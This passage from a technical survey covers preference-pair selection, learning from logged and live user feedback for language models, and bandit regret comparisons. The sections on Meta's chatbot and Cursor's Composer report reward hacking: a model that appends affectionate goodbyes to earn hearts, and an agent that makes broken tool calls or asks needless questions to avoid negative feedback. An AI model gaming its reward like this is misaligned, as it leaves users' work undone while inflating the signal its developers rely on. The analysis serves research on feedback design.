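InfoMax selects pairs in much the same way as the DeepMind algorithm, but it did worse than random selection in fine-tuning. For training reward models, it did no worse than random selection. The DeepMind team also used its comparisons to train a reward model rather than to update the policy directly.

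DTS, a dueling bandit method designed to keep regret low, did worse than choosing pairs at random. It found good responses but then mostly compared them with each other. According to the theory of Chen and colleagues, this should help a learner distinguish the best response from the second best. But DPO also uses the preferred response as an example of what to write and the other as an example of what to avoid, and Melikidze and colleagues argue that these examples are clearer when the gap in quality between the two is large.

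The dataset in the last row of the table always treats the response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, without using a judge. It produced the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model. Part of the gain in fine-tuning therefore seems to come from imitating strong models, so a high benchmark score doesn't prove that the dataset contains much information about preferences.

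Large gaps were also easy to find among the responses of 30 different models. Candidates that all come from one policy, as in the experiments by Oh and colleagues, are likely to be more alike. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) addresses this by having raters judge only a few responses, perhaps two, chosen to be both good and different from each other.

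With a fixed budget, judging more responses per prompt leaves room for fewer prompts. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) studied this trade-off for the test sets used to compare reward models. More responses per prompt made test accuracy a better predictor of how well a reward model would work in best-of-N sampling, but with a limited budget the benefit soon faded. There was no significant advantage for PPO.

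### Learning from logs

A live service usually shows one response and records what the user does with it, which is bandit feedback. The service can learn from these logs, but it has to account for how it chose the responses.

Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard. The service gives a short answer to 90% of easy questions and 10% of hard ones, and a long answer to the rest. The table shows how many users are satisfied.

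| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average in the log | Corrected average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 80% | 20% | 74% | 50% |
| Long answer | 90% | 50% | 54% | 70% |

In the log, short answers look better because users mostly saw them after easy questions. If the service records how likely it was to choose each answer, it can divide every result by that probability, as EXP3 does. A short answer to a hard question then counts nine times as much as one to an easy question, and the corrected averages show that long answers are better for both kinds of question.

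Importance weighting only works if every response had some chance of being shown. A service that always shows its most probable response collects no feedback on the others, and no later calculation can supply it. The weights are also unstable for long texts.

Artem Sokolov, Julia Kreutzer and Stefan Riezler studied learning from partial feedback in machine translation from about 2016. Their system produced one translation and received one score for it. In the early experiments, that score came from comparing the translation with a reference translation. In 2018, Kreutzer and Riezler worked with researchers at eBay on logs from real users. The users' five-star ratings were too unreliable to improve the translations, but signals from their searches helped.

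### Feedback from live users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained on reactions to Meta's AI chatbot. Users can mark a response with a heart, but only about 0.1% of responses receive one, so each response provides about 0.011 bits of information by the entropy formula. The team trained a reward model on a million examples, 10% of which had a heart. If those 100,000 examples with hearts were all different, collecting them would take about 100 million responses.

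This reward model predicts the chance of a heart for any response, so it fills in the missing feedback instead of reweighting the log. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the share of responses that received hearts. None of those versions had been trained to maximise the score, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable when a chatbot is trained to maximise it.

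The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test, a small weight on predicted hearts raised the number of hearts by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Each version answered at least a million prompts. At a base rate of 0.1%, a million prompts would bring about 1,000 hearts, so the 28% increase is nearly six standard errors and the 9.7% increase only about two.

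The larger weight also lowered the scores for helpfulness and safety. With too much emphasis on hearts, the model learned to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts when they say goodbye, so these endings earned more hearts without better answers.

Code editors receive much more frequent feedback. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that handles over 400 million requests a day and suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. According to the post, the retrained model makes 21% fewer suggestions and has a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, and users gained mainly by seeing fewer unwanted suggestions. For instance, if the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300 and ignored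 700, the new model would make 790, of which they would accept 303 and ignore 487.

Letting the model show nothing makes the feedback even more partial. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 3 points, a rejected one loses 1 and showing nothing earns 0. The model should then show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. But once it stops showing a certain kind of suggestion, it gets no more feedback on that kind, so it can't learn that users would now accept it.

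Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. A cycle of collecting feedback, training, testing and releasing a new version takes about five hours, so nearly all the feedback concerns the current model. Even so, the company calls the training signal noisy and needs large batches to make progress. According to a daily.dev summary of the results for Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

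According to the same summary, the agent avoided bad feedback by making broken tool calls, which escaped a negative reward, and by asking unnecessary questions instead of editing the code. Both behaviors exploit missing feedback, because users can't reject an edit that the agent never makes. A paid labeler comparing two complete responses would be more likely to notice that the agent had not done the work in one of them.

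Exploration can give live users worse options, so a service should use existing comparisons before it experiments on users. Agnihotri and colleagues designed an algorithm that starts from such comparisons and then learns from users' scores. It also estimates how competent the original raters were. The main term of its regret bound is √(T · K · ln K), where T is the number of users and K is the number of options. If the old data narrow 1,000 options down to 20 that could still be the best, this term falls from about 26,300 to 2,400 for 100,000 users.

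### Full information and bandit feedback side by side

When there are only a few options, researchers can measure the difference between the regimes directly. In *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026) studied a service that sends each prompt to one of six language models. They used a dataset in which GPT-4 had already judged all six models' answers, so they could choose how many judgements to reveal to the learner. The learner saw T = 60,000 prompts, each as a vector of 40 features.

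The learner could request feedback on only m of the prompts. Each request revealed the rewards of all six models under full information, but only the reward of the model that had answered under bandit feedback. Wei and colleagues proved regret bounds of order dT/√m for full information and dT · √(K/m) for bandit feedback, up to logarithmic factors. With six models (K = 6), these bounds differ by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, which is smaller than the measured difference.

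| Feedback requests m | Regret with full information | Regret with bandit feedback | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 3,583 | 5.3 |
| 2,000 | 441 | 3,084 | 7.0 |
| 5,000 | 214 | 2,296 | 10.7 |
| 10,000 | 128 | 1,839 | 14.4 |
| 20,000 | 74 | 1,568 | 21.3 |

Part of the difference comes from counting requests instead of judgements. A thousand requests under full information reveal 6,000 rewards and lead to a regret of 673. But even with 10,000 rewards, the bandit learner's regret is 2.7 times as high, at 1,839.

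Exploration probably explains much of the rest. Under full information, the learner can always send the prompt to the model that seems best. The bandit algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to each model's estimated reward, so it sends some prompts to models that turn out to be worse. With 20 times as many requests, regret fell by a factor of 9 under full information and only 2.3 under bandit feedback. The ratios in the table apply only to these two algorithms, and a bandit algorithm with a smaller bonus might have come closer to the full-information result.

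The algorithms search all past prompts and request feedback on the one that would add most to what they know about the features. With 20,000 requests, choosing prompts this way cut the bandit learner's regret by 25% compared with always asking about the current prompt. It made no clear difference under full information.
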